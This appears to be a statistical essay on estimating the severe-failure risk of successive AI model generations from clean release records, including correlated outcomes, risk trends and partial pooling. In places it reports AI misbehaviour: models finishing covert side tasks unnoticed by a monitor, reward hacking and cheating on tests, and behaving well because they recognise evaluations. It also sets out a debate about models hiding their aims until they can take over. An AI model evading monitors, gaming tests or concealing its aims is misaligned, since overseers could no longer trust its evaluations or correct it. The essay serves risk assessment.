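The last developer's twelve models were all perfectly safe, since any other kind would have failed. The thirteenth still has a 5% risk of failure because it is a new draw that has not been through the same selection.

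All three developers have the same chance of a clean record, and of any other record, so we can't tell from the outcomes which kind of developer we are looking at. *Learning Populations of Parameters* (Tian, Kong and Valiant, 2017) studies the general problem. If each member of a population has its own p and goes through t trials, the results contain information only about the first t moments of the distribution of p, which are the averages of p, p² and so on up to p^t. With one trial each, that is only the mean, so a thousand generations would give a precise estimate of m but no information about the spread around it. The paper also proves that every method of estimating the distribution has a worst-case expected error above 1/(4t), where the error is how far the estimated values of p would have to move, on average, to match the true ones. For one trial, this lower bound is 25 percentage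 points.

A second trial helps a great deal in judging how much the probabilities vary. In one example, someone tosses many coins twice each, and about a quarter of the coins come up heads both times, a quarter tails both times, and half one of each. Nearly all the coins must then be close to fair, because a mixture of biased coins with the same average would produce more matching pairs.

One might treat the two halves of an AI model generation's service life as two trials, assuming that their outcomes are independent given that generation's own risk. If every generation had a 5% risk of failure in each half, all 24 halves in a record of 12 generations would be clean with probability 29%. If 5% of generations were certain to fail in both halves and the rest were safe, the probability would be 54%. A clean record would therefore slightly favour the second possibility.

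Without repeated trials, the distribution of p can be determined only by making assumptions. *Estimating the Wasserstein barycenter of one-dimensional distributions under sparse sampling* (2026) describes the options of restricting the distributions under consideration or accepting bounds instead of an exact answer. If m is 5%, for instance, at most one generation in ten can have a p of 50% or more, since a larger share would push the mean above 5%. Someone who assumes that every generation has a p of either 0% or 50% can conclude that exactly one in ten has a p of 50%, but this precision comes from the assumption.

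The spread of failure probabilities across generations makes no difference to the forecast for an unexamined model, but it matters for deciding whether to examine one. If every generation has a 5% risk, no test can separate safe generations from dangerous ones. If one in twenty is certain to fail and the others are safe, a good enough test could remove all the risk. A developer can't tell from the release record which situation it is in.

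### Fixed but unequal probabilities

One can also avoid assuming any distribution. If the twelve past generations have fixed failure probabilities p₁ to p₁₂, possibly all different, and their outcomes are independent, then the exact bound applies to their average failure probability. The proof uses the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means, which states that the nth root of the product of n non-negative numbers is at most their average.

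1. The chance of a clean record is (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − p₁₂).
2. The average of these twelve factors is 1 − p̄, where p̄ is the average failure probability.
3. By the inequality, the twelfth root of the product is at most 1 − p̄, so the product is at most (1 − p̄)^12.
4. If p̄ is above 22.1%, then (1 − p̄)^12 is below 5%, and the chance of a clean record is lower still or the same.

A developer with an average risk above 22.1% therefore has less than a 5% chance of a clean record, however that risk is divided among its models. With two releases, replacing failure probabilities a and b with their average raises the chance that both are clean by ((a − b)/2)². This is never negative, so dividing the same average risk unevenly can't make a clean record more likely.

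Twelve releases with a 5% risk each have a 54% chance of all being clean. If six have a 1% risk and six have a 9% risk, the chance is 53.5%. If one has a 60% risk and the others have none, it is 40%. The average risk is 5% in all three cases, but a clean record is least likely when the risk is most concentrated.

Bancal and Sekatski (2022), in *Simple Buehler-optimal confidence intervals on the average success probability*, give a compact formula for the best possible bounds when probabilities are unequal. For twelve clean releases, it gives the same 22.1%. No lower figure would be valid, because the bound must also cover equal probabilities. They compare their intervals with a general-purpose inequality that also allows unequal probabilities and is easier to calculate. That inequality gives a much weaker bound of 35.3% for the same record.

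The bound on the average does little to limit the risk of any one generation. If eleven of the generations had no risk and the twelfth had a risk of 95%, the record would be clean 5% of the time. The bound on any single generation is therefore 95%, the same as if it had been the only release. The thirteenth generation's p doesn't appear in the product, so the record puts no bound on it without an assumption connecting it to the others.

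A ranking by risk is one such connection. Pluto and Tasche (2005), in *Estimating Probabilities of Default for Low Default Portfolios*, use one for banks whose borrowers have never defaulted. In their example, a bank sorts 800 borrowers into three grades, with 100 in the best, 400 in the middle and 300 in the worst. If the ranking is right, the best grade's default probability is no higher than the other grades', so its upper bound can use all 800 borrowers. The middle grade's bound can use the 700 borrowers in the middle and worst grades, and the worst grade's can use only its own 300. The 95% upper bounds are 0.37% for the best grade, 0.43% for the middle and 0.99% for the worst.

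The same method works for AI models ranked by capability. Suppose five of the twelve releases could only return text, four could use tools under supervision, and three could work unsupervised. Suppose also that everyone agrees risk increases in that order.

| Kind of model | Clean releases that count | 95% upper bound on p |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 12 | 22.1% |
| Tools under supervision | 7 | 34.8% |
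| Unsupervised | 3 | 63.2% |

The calculation treats p as equal within each group. The full record counts toward the estimate for the safest models, but only three releases count toward the estimate for a new unsupervised model, which people are more likely to worry about.

### Hoeffding's general result

The proof above covers only clean records. Hoeffding (1956), in *On the Distribution of the Number of Successes in Independent Trials*, settled the general case. For a given average, the number of failures is most variable when every trial has the same probability. Tang and Tang (2019), in *The Poisson binomial distribution*, give the variance as

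n × p̄ × (1 − p̄) − the sum of (pᵢ − p̄)² over all n trials

The variance of the number of failures is 0.57 for twelve independent releases with a 5% risk each, and 0.24 if one release has a 60% risk and the rest have none. The expected number of failures is 0.6 in both cases. For a given expected number, differences in failure probability between releases make the total more predictable, because an outcome with a probability near 0 or 1 is less uncertain than one in between.

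Hoeffding also showed that when p̄ is at least (k + 1)/n, k or fewer failures are no more likely under unequal probabilities than under equal ones with the same average. For one failure in twelve releases, p̄ must be at least 16.7%. The upper bound after one failure, 33.9%, exceeds this, so it remains valid for the average when generations differ.

The condition matters at lower averages, where unequal probabilities can make a low count more likely. If one release is certain to fail and the other eleven cannot fail, the average failure probability is 8.3% and there is never more than one failure. If all twelve instead have an 8.3% chance of failing, the chance of at most one failure is only 74%.

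Mattner and Tasto (2014) report in *Confidence intervals for average success probabilities* that several papers wrongly claimed the exact one-sided bounds are always valid for unequal probabilities, a mistake they trace to an unclear remark by Hoeffding. At 95% confidence, the upper bound is valid for up to n − 2 failures, or ten out of twelve, so the mistake doesn't affect a developer whose record has few failures. With eleven failures out of twelve, the bound has to rise, but only from 99.57% to 99.58%.

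### Causes that generations share

So far, we have assumed that each generation's outcome is independent of the others once its own p is fixed. But a developer's models may be trained on similarly filtered data, use the same training method, or descend from one pretrained network. A flaw in something they share could make many of them fail, and without that flaw they might all avoid failure.

In a simple model of this, each of many developers has its own p, which is the same for all its generations and which nobody knows. Across developers, p follows a Beta(a, b) distribution, which here describes real differences between developers rather than one person's uncertainty. The average p across developers is m = a/(a + b), and the outcomes of two generations from the same developer have correlation 1/(a + b + 1).

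A correlation of 0.5 means a + b = 1, so a = m and b = 1 − m. The bound on m then follows in three steps.

1. A developer's first release is clean with probability 1 − m. After one clean release the next is clean with probability 1 − m/2, after two with probability 1 − m/3, and so on.
2. Twelve clean releases therefore have probability (1 − m) × (1 − m/2) × (1 − m/3) × … × (1 − m/12).
3. This product equals 5% when m is about 0.725.

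The 95% upper bound on the average across developers is thus about 72%. Twelve independent clean releases would give 22.1% and two would give 77.6%, so twelve models from one developer contain little more information about developers in general than two models from different developers.

The same correlation makes the record more informative about that developer's own next model. After twelve clean releases, the thirteenth fails with probability m/13, which is at most 5.6% given the upper bound on m. The table gives the results for other correlations.

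| Correlation between one developer's releases | 95% upper bound on the average across developers | Developer's thirteenth release fails, if the average is at that bound | Developer's thirteenth release fails, if the average is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 22% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 33% | 14% | 2.1% |
| 0.2 | 43% | 11% | 1.3% |
| 0.5 | 72% | 5.6% | 0.4% |
| 1 | 95% | 0% | 0% |

If there is no correlation between a developer's releases, its record predicts its own next model no better than it predicts another developer's. With perfect correlation, one clean release would show that all the developer's other releases will be clean, but it would be weak evidence about other developers. A regulator setting rules for a whole industry should therefore draw different conclusions from the same twelve releases than a customer deciding whether to trust one company's next model.

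A clean record from one developer isn't enough to determine how large the correlation is. If the average failure probability across developers is 5%, the probability of twelve clean releases is 54% with no correlation and 85% with a correlation of 0.5. That favours correlation only slightly, and a different average could reverse the comparison. A better estimate would require records from many developers, including some with failures, to show whether failures cluster in certain companies. The correlation of 0.5 is illustrative, and it is strong enough that, with a 5% average, a severe failure in one release raises the next release's risk to 52.5%.

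The low forecasts in the last two columns also depend on the thirteenth model sharing whatever kept the first twelve clean. If that was the training method and the developer replaces it, the new model is effectively the first release of a new developer. The clean record no longer lowers its failure probability, which returns to m. This is 5% if the average is 5%, and could be as high as 72% if we know only the bound.

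Correlations in bank lending are less extreme. Whether a borrower defaults depends partly on conditions that affect all borrowers, so Pluto and Tasche repeat their calculation with a shared factor in the model. They set the correlation between the values of borrowers' assets at 12%, the lowest figure that international banking rules used for companies. For the 300 borrowers in the worst grade, none of whom defaulted, the bounds change as follows.

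| Confidence level | Independent defaults | Correlated defaults |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.23% | 0.37% |
| 95% | 0.99% | 2.78% |
| 99.9% | 2.28% | 9.84% |

The correlation raises the bound by about 60% at the lowest confidence level and more than quadruples it at the highest. A year without defaults may have been a good year for all borrowers, and a bank that wants more confidence has to give that possibility more weight.

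### Doubts about independence in a nuclear-plant assessment

The correlations above were given, but an assessor usually doesn't know whether trials are correlated at all. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, ask how much such doubts should reduce confidence in software that has passed every test. They use a model with two unknowns. One is x, the overall probability of failure, and the other is λ, the probability that a failure is followed by another. If λ equals x, the tests are independent, and if λ is larger, failures come in clusters. The chance that n tests in a row are clean is

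(1 − x) × (1 − (1 − λ) × x/(1 − x))^(n − 1)

If releases followed this model and λ were 0.5, the upper bound after twelve clean ones would be about 30% instead of 22.1%.

Their main example is the safety protection system of a nuclear power plant, which has to act only when something goes wrong. The target, taken from the assessment of Sizewell B in the United Kingdom, is at most one failure per 10,000 demands. If the tests are independent, about 46,000 tests without a failure give 99% confidence that the system meets the target. This reasoning can fail completely if the results are clustered. If λ is 1, a system either passes every test or fails every test, so one that just misses the target has a 0.9999 chance of passing them all, however many there are.

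Salako and Zhao imagine three assessors with different priors. All three expect one failure per 10,000 demands on average, but before testing they are 60%, 63% and 83% confident that the system meets the target. Each also assigns a 5% probability to positive correlation between tests and 5% to negative correlation. Salako and Zhao then calculate the lowest confidence consistent with these beliefs. For the assessor who starts at 63%, their formula gives approximately the following.

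| Clean tests | Confidence if the tests are independent | Lowest confidence with the 5% doubts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63% | 63% |
| 10,000 | 86% | 79% |
| 20,000 | 95% | 83% |
| 100,000 | Over 99.9% | 65% |
| 1,000,000 | Over 99.9% | 17% |

At first the two columns are fairly close. Later, more clean tests make the cautious assessor less confident. A system with independent test results would be very unlikely to pass a million tests unless its failure probability were far below the target, and the assessor's prior gives little weight to such low values. The hypothesis that the system misses the target but passes every test predicts the results almost perfectly, so its probability grows from the original 5% until it dominates. Salako and Zhao prove that the lowest confidence eventually falls to zero for any positive amount of doubt about positive correlation. Doubt about negative correlation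 has almost no effect, because a long clean run is evidence against failures that alternate with successes.

Even a very small doubt about independence can greatly raise the bound on a system's failure probability. In an example from *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, a system that cannot be fault-free passes 100,000 tests. If the tests are independent, the 99% bound on its failure probability is 0.000047. An assessor who gives positive correlation a probability of 0.35% may have to accept a bound of 0.1, about 2,000 times higher. The effect is less severe if the system might be fault-free, since a fault-free system would also pass any number of tests. An assessor who starts out 70% sure the system is fault-free and has a 5% doubt about positive correlation can end up at least about 93% confident that the system meets its target.

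These results are worst cases because they put all of the assessor's doubt on perfect correlation and on failure probabilities just above the target, where it reduces confidence most. An assessor with reason to expect only mild clustering would lose much less confidence. The results also concern the overall failure probability, not the next test. If λ is 1, a system that has passed one test will pass the next one too, so perfect correlation undermines confidence in the target but also implies continued success. Salako and Zhao leave open whether doubt about correlation would weaken forecasts of failure-free operation less than it weakens bounds on the overall rate.

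A forecast depends on why the clean results are correlated. Salako and Zhao suggest that the tests may have been unusually easy, or that the program checking the results may have missed failures. A developer's twelve releases could likewise be clean because their users gave them only simple tasks. That would help the next release only if its users also gave it simple tasks.

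## Risk that rises or falls from one generation to the next

If risk varies between generations in no particular order, the exact bound still holds for their average risk. But many differences between AI models follow the order of release. Newer models tend to be more capable, work longer without supervision and have more users, all of which could make a severe failure more likely. Their safety training may also be better, which could make such a failure less likely. A rise or fall in risk across generations breaks exchangeability, because a single failure is then more likely at one end of the record than at the other.

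### Capability and safety training

Anthropic tracks capability with an index that combines many benchmark results and sets Claude Sonnet 3.5, from June 2024, at 130. Claude Mythos 5 scores 159.5, the later Opus 5 scores 160.7, and Mythos 5.1, released after both, scores 162.0. Autonomy, which METR measures by the length of the software tasks that models can complete, has risen too. *The Perilous State of Frontier AI* cites METR's estimates that this length doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, and about every four months from 2024. At the faster pace, the length doubles with each generation if a developer releases a model every four months.

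Safety training has improved in some of the same models. When OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more severe misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But according to OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, Astra meets the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. With the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Astra may therefore misbehave less often than Sol and still be more likely to cause a disaster, since each lapse could do more damage.

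In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that the model did better than Sonnet 4.6 on most measures of alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches what its developer intends. Anthropic also rated the model's alignment risk as very low, but higher than that of earlier Sonnet models.

The safeguards around a model also change. Anthropic tested how often its models could complete a covert side task without a monitoring model noticing. With extended reasoning off, Mythos 5.1 succeeded 22% of the time against the current monitor, while the older Mythos Preview had succeeded 15% of the time against the weaker monitor then in use. With extended reasoning on, the rates were 13.9% for Mythos 5.1 and 15% for Mythos Preview, so whether the newer model and monitor are safer together depends on whether extended reasoning is on.

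The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, argues that capabilities are improving faster than alignment techniques. On this view, the true risk keeps rising until a disaster happens, and the absence of a disaster so far offsets only a little of that rise. The evidence on how often models misbehave is less clear. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, reviewed studies of models that get high scores in ways nobody intended, for example by cheating on a test. More capable models cheated in more sophisticated ways, but the studies disagreed about whether they cheated more often. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, found that more capable models generally cheated more often, except among GPT models. The ImpossibleBench study found the same pattern, except among Claude models, while SpecBench found that more capable models cheated less often.

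### The bound for a known trend

If we knew how risk changed from one generation to the next, we could still calculate a bound. The calculation uses the hazard, −ln(1 − p), instead of p, because the hazards of independent releases can be added. A release with p = 10% has a hazard of 0.105. Doubling the hazard gives p = 19%, which is also the chance of at least one failure in two independent releases with p = 10% each.

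1. A release with hazard h is clean with probability e^(−h). Several independent releases are all clean with probability e^(−H), where H is the sum of their hazards.
2. Suppose that each generation's hazard is c × w, where the weight w follows a known trend and c is an unknown constant. If risk doubles every generation, the weights are 1, 2, 4 and so on.
3. If the twelve past weights add up to W, the record is clean with probability e^(−c × W). This equals 5% when c = −ln(0.05)/W.
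4. At that value of c, the next release is clean with probability 0.05^(w_next/W). The 95% upper bound on its failure probability is therefore 1 − 0.05^(w_next/W).

The record is therefore equivalent to W/w_next clean releases at the next model's level of risk. A forecast again needs a prior. If the first release has weight 1 and its p has a uniform prior, the next release fails with probability w_next/(1 + W + w_next). This reduces to Laplace's rule when all the weights are equal.

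| Hazard from one generation to the next | Clean releases the record is worth | 95% upper bound for the thirteenth | Forecast for the thirteenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 12 | 22% | 7.1% |
| Grows by 20% | 4.4 | 49% | 18% |
| Doubles | 1.0 | 95% | 50% |
| Halves | 8,190 | 0.04% | 0.008% |

If the hazard doubles each generation, the thirteenth release has slightly more of it than the first twelve combined, so the whole record counts for no more than one clean release. The forecast stays at 50%, the same as for the first release, however long the clean run lasts. Even if the hazard grows by only 20% a generation, no clean record is worth more than five clean releases, and the bound never falls below 45%.

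The hazard can grow even if safety training improves with every generation. If use doubles each generation while better training cuts the hazard per use by 40%, the total hazard changes by a factor of 2 × 0.6 = 1.2, the 20% growth in the table. Or suppose that hazard rises in proportion to the length of task a model can complete. For a developer with three releases a year, METR's seven-month doubling time would then give a bound of 77%, and the four-month one would give 95%. These are only illustrations, since nobody knows how the hazard depends on task length.

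The 0.04% bound holds only if the hazard keeps halving through the thirteenth release. If the hazard halved eleven times and a new ability then returned it to its starting level, the bound for the thirteenth release would be 77.6%, the same as after two clean releases with constant risk.

### Why the record can't identify the trend

The four bounds in the table all come from the same record of twelve clean releases. That record doesn't help us choose among them, because it is almost certain under any of the trends if c is small enough.

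In a Bayesian calculation, the choice of prior determines whether twelve clean releases favour a falling or a rising hazard. With a uniform prior on the first release's p, the record has a probability of 33% if the hazard halves each time and 0.02% if it doubles, so it favours halving by about 1,400 to 1. With a uniform prior on the twelfth release's p instead, the two probabilities swap and the record favours doubling by the same factor. Someone equally ignorant about the first model and the latest one has no reason to prefer either prior.

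### Before and after a threshold

Risk might also be zero for many generations and then appear. Suppose that a severe failure requires some capability that none of the first twelve models had. All twelve would then have been clean whatever the risk from models with that capability, so Bayes' theorem leaves the prior for those models unchanged. Someone who thought such a model had a 30% chance of failing severely should still think so after twelve clean releases. If two of the twelve had the capability, only those two would count, and the 95% upper confidence bound on the risk from the next such model would be 77.6%.

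Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make an argument of this kind in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which predicts that a superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, part of the book's online supplement, they write that developers must align an AI "Before it is powerful enough and capable enough to kill you". The alignment must then still hold After, when a superintelligence could kill everyone if it preferred to. An AI in these later conditions sees killing everyone as a realistic option, while an AI that is safe to test does not.

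They compare this to making a co-worker called Bob dictator of a country after a trial as mock dictator of a town. In the trial, the townspeople are watching and can still beat Bob up, so good behaviour there is weak evidence about what he would do with an army. Developers could try to trick a weaker AI into believing it has a chance to take over. But an AI that falls for fake weapons differs from one that has built a real weapon and understands it in detail.

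A large body of successful predictions would not be enough either. Newtonian mechanics predicted almost everything people could observe, and the only signs of its limits were small anomalies, such as a slight discrepancy in Mercury's orbit. Yet anyone who used it to send a payload to a distant planet at close to the speed of light would have got the wrong results.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak, who works on AI alignment, replied in *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* that capabilities have grown continuously so far. Barak pictures a long sequence of models, each somewhat more capable than the last and each in real use. If alignment methods were failing, the failures would get larger, and people would see many of them before any model could kill everyone. There would be no warning only if a model wanted nothing short of taking over the world, identified with later models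 closely enough to wait for one of them to act, and hid its aims perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. Barak grants that people might explain the warnings away, but they would then have had many chances and missed them all.

Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the gap is between failures people can learn from and failures that leave nobody alive to learn. Yudkowsky argued that even if AI crosses this gap gradually, lessons from one side must still hold on the other. Another commenter described how researchers could lack the evidence they need even if progress is gradual. Models might be able to hide their aims reliably at a capability level far below the one needed to take over. Researchers could then catch and study only the models too weak to hide their aims, which may differ in important ways from those able to take over.

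Gradual change alone doesn't make the clean record informative, because a hazard that doubles every generation also changes gradually, and its bound is 95%. Barak's argument adds the claim that smaller failures come first. The break-ins by Claude models that Anthropic disclosed in 2026 fit that prediction. They don't show whether a fix that works on today's models would also work on a model that could take over, so Yudkowsky's point still holds on that question. Even if Barak is right, the useful evidence is the pattern of smaller failures, which a yes-or-no record of severe ones leaves out.

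### Testing whether order matters

A permutation test checks a record for signs that order matters. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes such tests as tests of exchangeability. Before looking at the data, the analyst chooses a statistic, such as how late the failures come. The p-value (unrelated to p) is the share of all possible orders in which that statistic is at least as high as in the observed order. Analysts usually treat a p-value below 5% as evidence against exchangeability.

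A record with no failures is the same in every order, so its p-value is always 1. If only the last of the twelve releases failed severely, the p-value is 1/12, or 8.3%. This is the lowest possible for a single failure, so no record with one failure can have a p-value below 5%. Two failures can occupy 66 different pairs of positions, so if the last two releases failed, the p-value is 1/66, or 1.5%. Failures in tenth and twelfth place give 3.0%, and every other pair gives more than 5%.

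Such a test would usually miss a real trend. Suppose the odds of severe failure, meaning the probability of failure divided by the probability of a clean release, grow by 20% each generation. Even among records with exactly two failures, the test would detect the trend only about 12% of the time.

*Testing exchangeability* (2021) develops tests that an analyst can update after each new outcome and stop once the evidence is strong enough. One such test divides the record's probability under a rival hypothesis, such as rising risk, by its highest probability under any constant p. A large ratio is evidence against exchangeability. A clean record has probability 1 when p = 0, so its ratio can never exceed 1, and this test cannot detect a trend however many clean releases there are.

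### Trends in evaluation scores

Graded scores contain more information about order than yes-or-no outcomes do. Twelve different scores can occur in 479,001,600 orders, so a perfectly rising sequence would have a p-value of about two in a billion.

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) provides comparable scores for successive models, though they measure originality and not safety. Parikh asked 105 language models to name one example from each of 96 categories, such as trees, and scored how unusual their answers were compared with other models' answers. The scores were 1.00 for Claude Opus 4.5, 1.14 for Opus 4.6, 1.12 for Opus 4.7 and 1.21 for Opus 4.8. A permutation test can check these scores for a rising trend.

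1. Four models form six pairs. The later model scored higher in five of them, all except Opus 4.6 and 4.7.
2. The four scores can occur in 24 orders. All six pairs rise in one of these orders, and exactly five rise in another three.
3. The p-value is therefore 4/24, or 17%.

A perfect rise would have given 1/24, or 4.2%, so four scores are barely enough to detect a rise. The result also depends on where the series starts. Adding the much older Claude 3 Haiku, which scored 2.29, leaves five rising pairs out of ten, the average expected by chance.

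Parikh ran a larger test on 58 models from six developers, shuffling the release order of each developer's models 20,000 times. Answers had become less unusual over time (p = 0.042), but Parikh found no overall trend after adjusting for each model's tier, its place in the developer's range. If a developer released its large models first and its small ones later, a difference between sizes could look like a trend between generations.

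Differences within a generation can be large in safety tests too. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has reports, dated six days apart in November 2026, on two versions of Gemini 4 called Hydrogen and Neon. Hydrogen cheated in 18.6% of runs on ordinary tasks and Neon in 8.0%. Someone who mistook the two versions for successive generations would conclude that the cheating rate had fallen by more than half.

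Comparing each model with its predecessor is one way to look for a common direction. Of the nine product families in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, five had a lower rate of violations in the newer model and four had a higher one. If the order within each pair made no difference, the rate would be equally likely to rise or fall. Five against four is the most even split possible with nine families, so the p-value for a trend in either direction is 1. For a p-value below 5%, at least eight of the nine would have had to change in the same direction.

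*The Moving Target* (2026) also found no consistent improvement or decline across generations of open chat models. In 40 comparisons of adjacent generations on trust benchmarks, the newer model did worse in 47.5%. Scores changed by 8.0 percentage points on average, compared with 2.2 in a reference calculation of chance variation.

*The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures* (2026) found that, across four major version changes, the newer models scored lower on undesirable traits such as sycophancy in 26 of 30 comparisons, with a p-value of 3 in 100,000. That calculation treats the comparisons as independent, but they come from only four pairs of models, and one change in training could affect several traits at once. If each version change counts as a single coin toss, even a drop in all four would give a p-value of 1/16, or 6.3%. Smaller updates showed no such pattern; for example,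 four of eight scores fell from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2.

Adding more test questions doesn't solve the shortage of generations. *V³AST-Bench* (2026), which tests the safety of coding agents, compared Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.8 on 719 combinations of a task and the software that runs the model. On 227 of them, testers saw harmful behaviour from Opus 4.6 but not from Opus 4.8, and on only seven did they see the reverse. Such a lopsided result would be very unlikely if the two models were equally safe. But it measures only one step between models, and the next step could go the other way. In Anthropic's own audit of misaligned behaviour, Opus 5 did better than Mythos 5, but Mythos 5.1 then did slightly worse than Opus 5, although capability rose at both steps.

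A trend in test scores may also differ from the trend in real behaviour. The AI policy publication Transformer reports that GPT-6 Astra is remarkably aware of being evaluated, which raises the concern that it behaves well in order to pass. If each generation recognises tests more often than the last, scores can keep improving while behaviour in ordinary use stays the same or gets worse.

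## Partial pooling of evidence from earlier generations

Even if order matters across the whole record, it may not matter within parts of it. Suppose that eight of the twelve releases were chat models, which only return text, and four were agents, which can also run programs and send email. Someone might judge the releases partially exchangeable, meaning that swapping the results of two chat models, or of two agents, would not change the probability of the record, but moving a failure from a chat model to an agent would.

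Full exchangeability reduces the 4,096 possible sequences of outcomes to thirteen counts. Partial exchangeability reduces them to 45 pairs of counts, because there can be anywhere from 0 to 8 failures among the chat models and from 0 to 4 among the agents. De Finetti, who introduced the idea in 1938, also extended the theorem. If both kinds of release could continue without limit, there is a joint prior μ over two failure probabilities, p_chat and p_agent, and the clean record has probability

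∫∫ (1 − p_chat)^8 × (1 − p_agent)^4 dμ(p_chat, p_agent)

Fortini and Petrone recount de Finetti's example of two coins. If the coins look identical, we can treat all their tosses as one exchangeable sequence. If they are completely different, tosses of one tell us nothing about the other. If they look almost alike, tosses of one still affect our forecast for the other, but less directly. According to Huttegger (2016), in *The Problem of Analogical Inference in Inductive Logic*, de Finetti regarded this as reasoning by analogy and thought such judgements require knowledge of the situation. Sorting releases into chat models and agents likewise requires a view about what causes severe failures.

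### Similar cases or many cases

The simplest approach is to give each group its own bound and forecast, using only its own releases.

| Releases counted | Clean releases | Exact 95% bound | Laplace's forecast for the next one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat models | 8 | 31% | 10% |
| Agents | 4 | 53% | 17% |
| All twelve | 12 | 22% | 7.1% |

The bound for agents is more than twice the pooled bound, even though no agent has failed. Ranking agents as the riskier group, as Pluto and Tasche ranked borrowers, would not lower the bound for agents.

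Pooling can understate the risk for one group if the groups differ. Suppose that chat models have a 1% probability of failure and agents have a 30% probability. All twelve releases will then be clean 22% of the time, and whenever they are, the pooled 95% bound will be too low for the next agent. A 95% bound should be wrong at most 5% of the time.

Splitting the record discards useful evidence if the groups are alike. If both kinds of model have a 5% risk, the bound of 53% is valid but needlessly high. Lowering it to 22% would require eight more clean agents, which would take over two and a half years at three releases a year. The record can also be split indefinitely into smaller groups. If only one of the four agents worked overnight without supervision, the bound for that kind of agent is 95%.

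### Letting the groups inform each other

A joint prior μ over p_chat and p_agent allows partial pooling. If μ puts all its weight on cases where the two probabilities are equal, the releases are fully pooled. If the two are independent under μ, the chat models have no effect on the forecast for agents. A common way to get something in between is a hierarchical model, in which each group's failure probability is drawn from a shared distribution that is itself unknown.

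For example, suppose a developer is equally likely to be careful or careless, and has one failure probability for chat models and another for agents. If the developer is careful, the two probabilities are independent draws from a Beta(1, 19) distribution, which has a mean of 5%. If it is careless, they are independent draws from the uniform distribution.

1. Four clean agents have probability 19/23, or 83%, if the developer is careful and 1/5 if it is careless. They raise the probability that it is careful from 50% to 81%, and the next agent fails with probability 6.6%.
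2. Eight clean chat models have probability 19/27, or 70%, if the developer is careful and 1/9 if it is careless. Adding them raises the probability that it is careful to 96%, and the forecast for the next agent falls to 4.6%.

The chat models affect the forecast for agents only by changing how careful the developer seems.

*Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2018) uses a hierarchical model to judge a development process by its earlier products. In one example, an assessor starts with a 5% doubt that at least 90% of the products are free of faults. Ten products that have each handled 10,000 demands without failure reduce the doubt to 2.1%, and it would still be 2.1% if each had handled a million. Fifty products with 10,000 demands each would reduce it to 0.05%. Longer use of the same products soon stops adding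 evidence about the process that made them, and the same is true of further requests to the same AI models.

A hierarchical model still needs an assumption about how similar the groups are. The table uses a simple prior in which chat models and agents either share one p or have two independent ones, and each p has a uniform prior.

| Initial probability of a shared p | Probability after the clean record | Next agent fails |
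|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 17% |
| 10% | 28% | 14% |
| 50% | 78% | 9.3% |
| 90% | 97% | 7.4% |
| 100% | 100% | 7.1% |

How strongly the clean record favours a shared p depends on the priors. With uniform priors, the record has probability 1/13 if p is shared and 1/9 × 1/5 = 1/45 if it is not, a ratio of about 3.5, because under these priors two separate clean runs are a bigger coincidence than one. With Beta(1, 99) priors, the ratio is 1.003, so the record is almost no evidence either way.

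A few failures wouldn't necessarily show whether agents and chat models share the same p. With uniform priors, one failure among the four agents and none among the chat models would favour a shared p by only 1.15 to 1. Failures in all four agents and no chat models would favour separate values by 143 to 1. Unless the result is that lopsided, the degree of sharing after a dozen outcomes depends mostly on the prior.

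Sharing evidence between groups can also mean that a clean record in one group raises the estimated risk in another. *Nonparametric priors with full-range borrowing of information* (2023) points out that prior knowledge may imply that two groups tend to differ. Suppose that a developer's only safety team concentrated on either chat models or agents, with equal probability, and that models of the kind it concentrated on have a 1% risk of failing, while the others have a 20% risk. After four clean agents alone, the next agent has a 6.7% chance of failing. Adding eight clean chat models raises this to 14%, because their clean record makes it more likely that the team concentrated on chat.

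The degree of sharing matters less as a group builds up its own record. After 100 clean generations of agents, far more than any developer has, Laplace's forecast for the next one is 1/102 without the chat models and 1/110 with them. Catalano, Lavenant and Mascari (2025), in *Measuring Partial Exchangeability with Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, show the same effect in a model for graded measurements, whatever process produced the data.

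Groups can also lie along a scale. In an example from Fortini and Petrone, hospitals give different doses of a drug, and under the prior, hospitals with close doses have similar success rates. For AI models, the equivalent of dose could be the number of hours a model works without supervision. If the thirteenth release will work for longer than any earlier one, all the evidence about it is indirect, and the forecast depends on how quickly risk changes with hours under the prior.

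### Counting older releases at a discount

A simpler method is to count each less relevant release as a fraction of a release. The statisticians Ibrahim and Chen proposed this method, called the power prior, in 2000, and medical researchers use it to include patients from earlier studies. The fraction, written a₀, ranges from 0 (ignore the old data) to 1 (pool them in full). *Bayesian methods in clinical trials* explains that a₀ stops at 1 because it generally makes no sense to give old data more weight than new.

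The power prior gets its name from raising the probability of the old data to the power a₀. With a uniform prior and the chat models at half weight (a₀ = 1/2), the forecast for the next agent takes three steps to calculate.

1. Eight clean chat models have probability (1 − p)^8. At half weight this becomes (1 − p)^4.
2. The four clean agents count in full and contribute another (1 − p)^4, so the product is (1 − p)^8.
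3. This is the same as for eight clean releases at full weight, so Laplace's rule gives 1/10.

In general, the forecast is 1/(6 + 8 × a₀).

| Weight on each chat model, a₀ | Clean releases in effect | Next agent fails | Bayesian 95% upper bound on p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1/6, or 17% | 45% |
| 0.25 | 6 | 1/8, or 12.5% | 35% |
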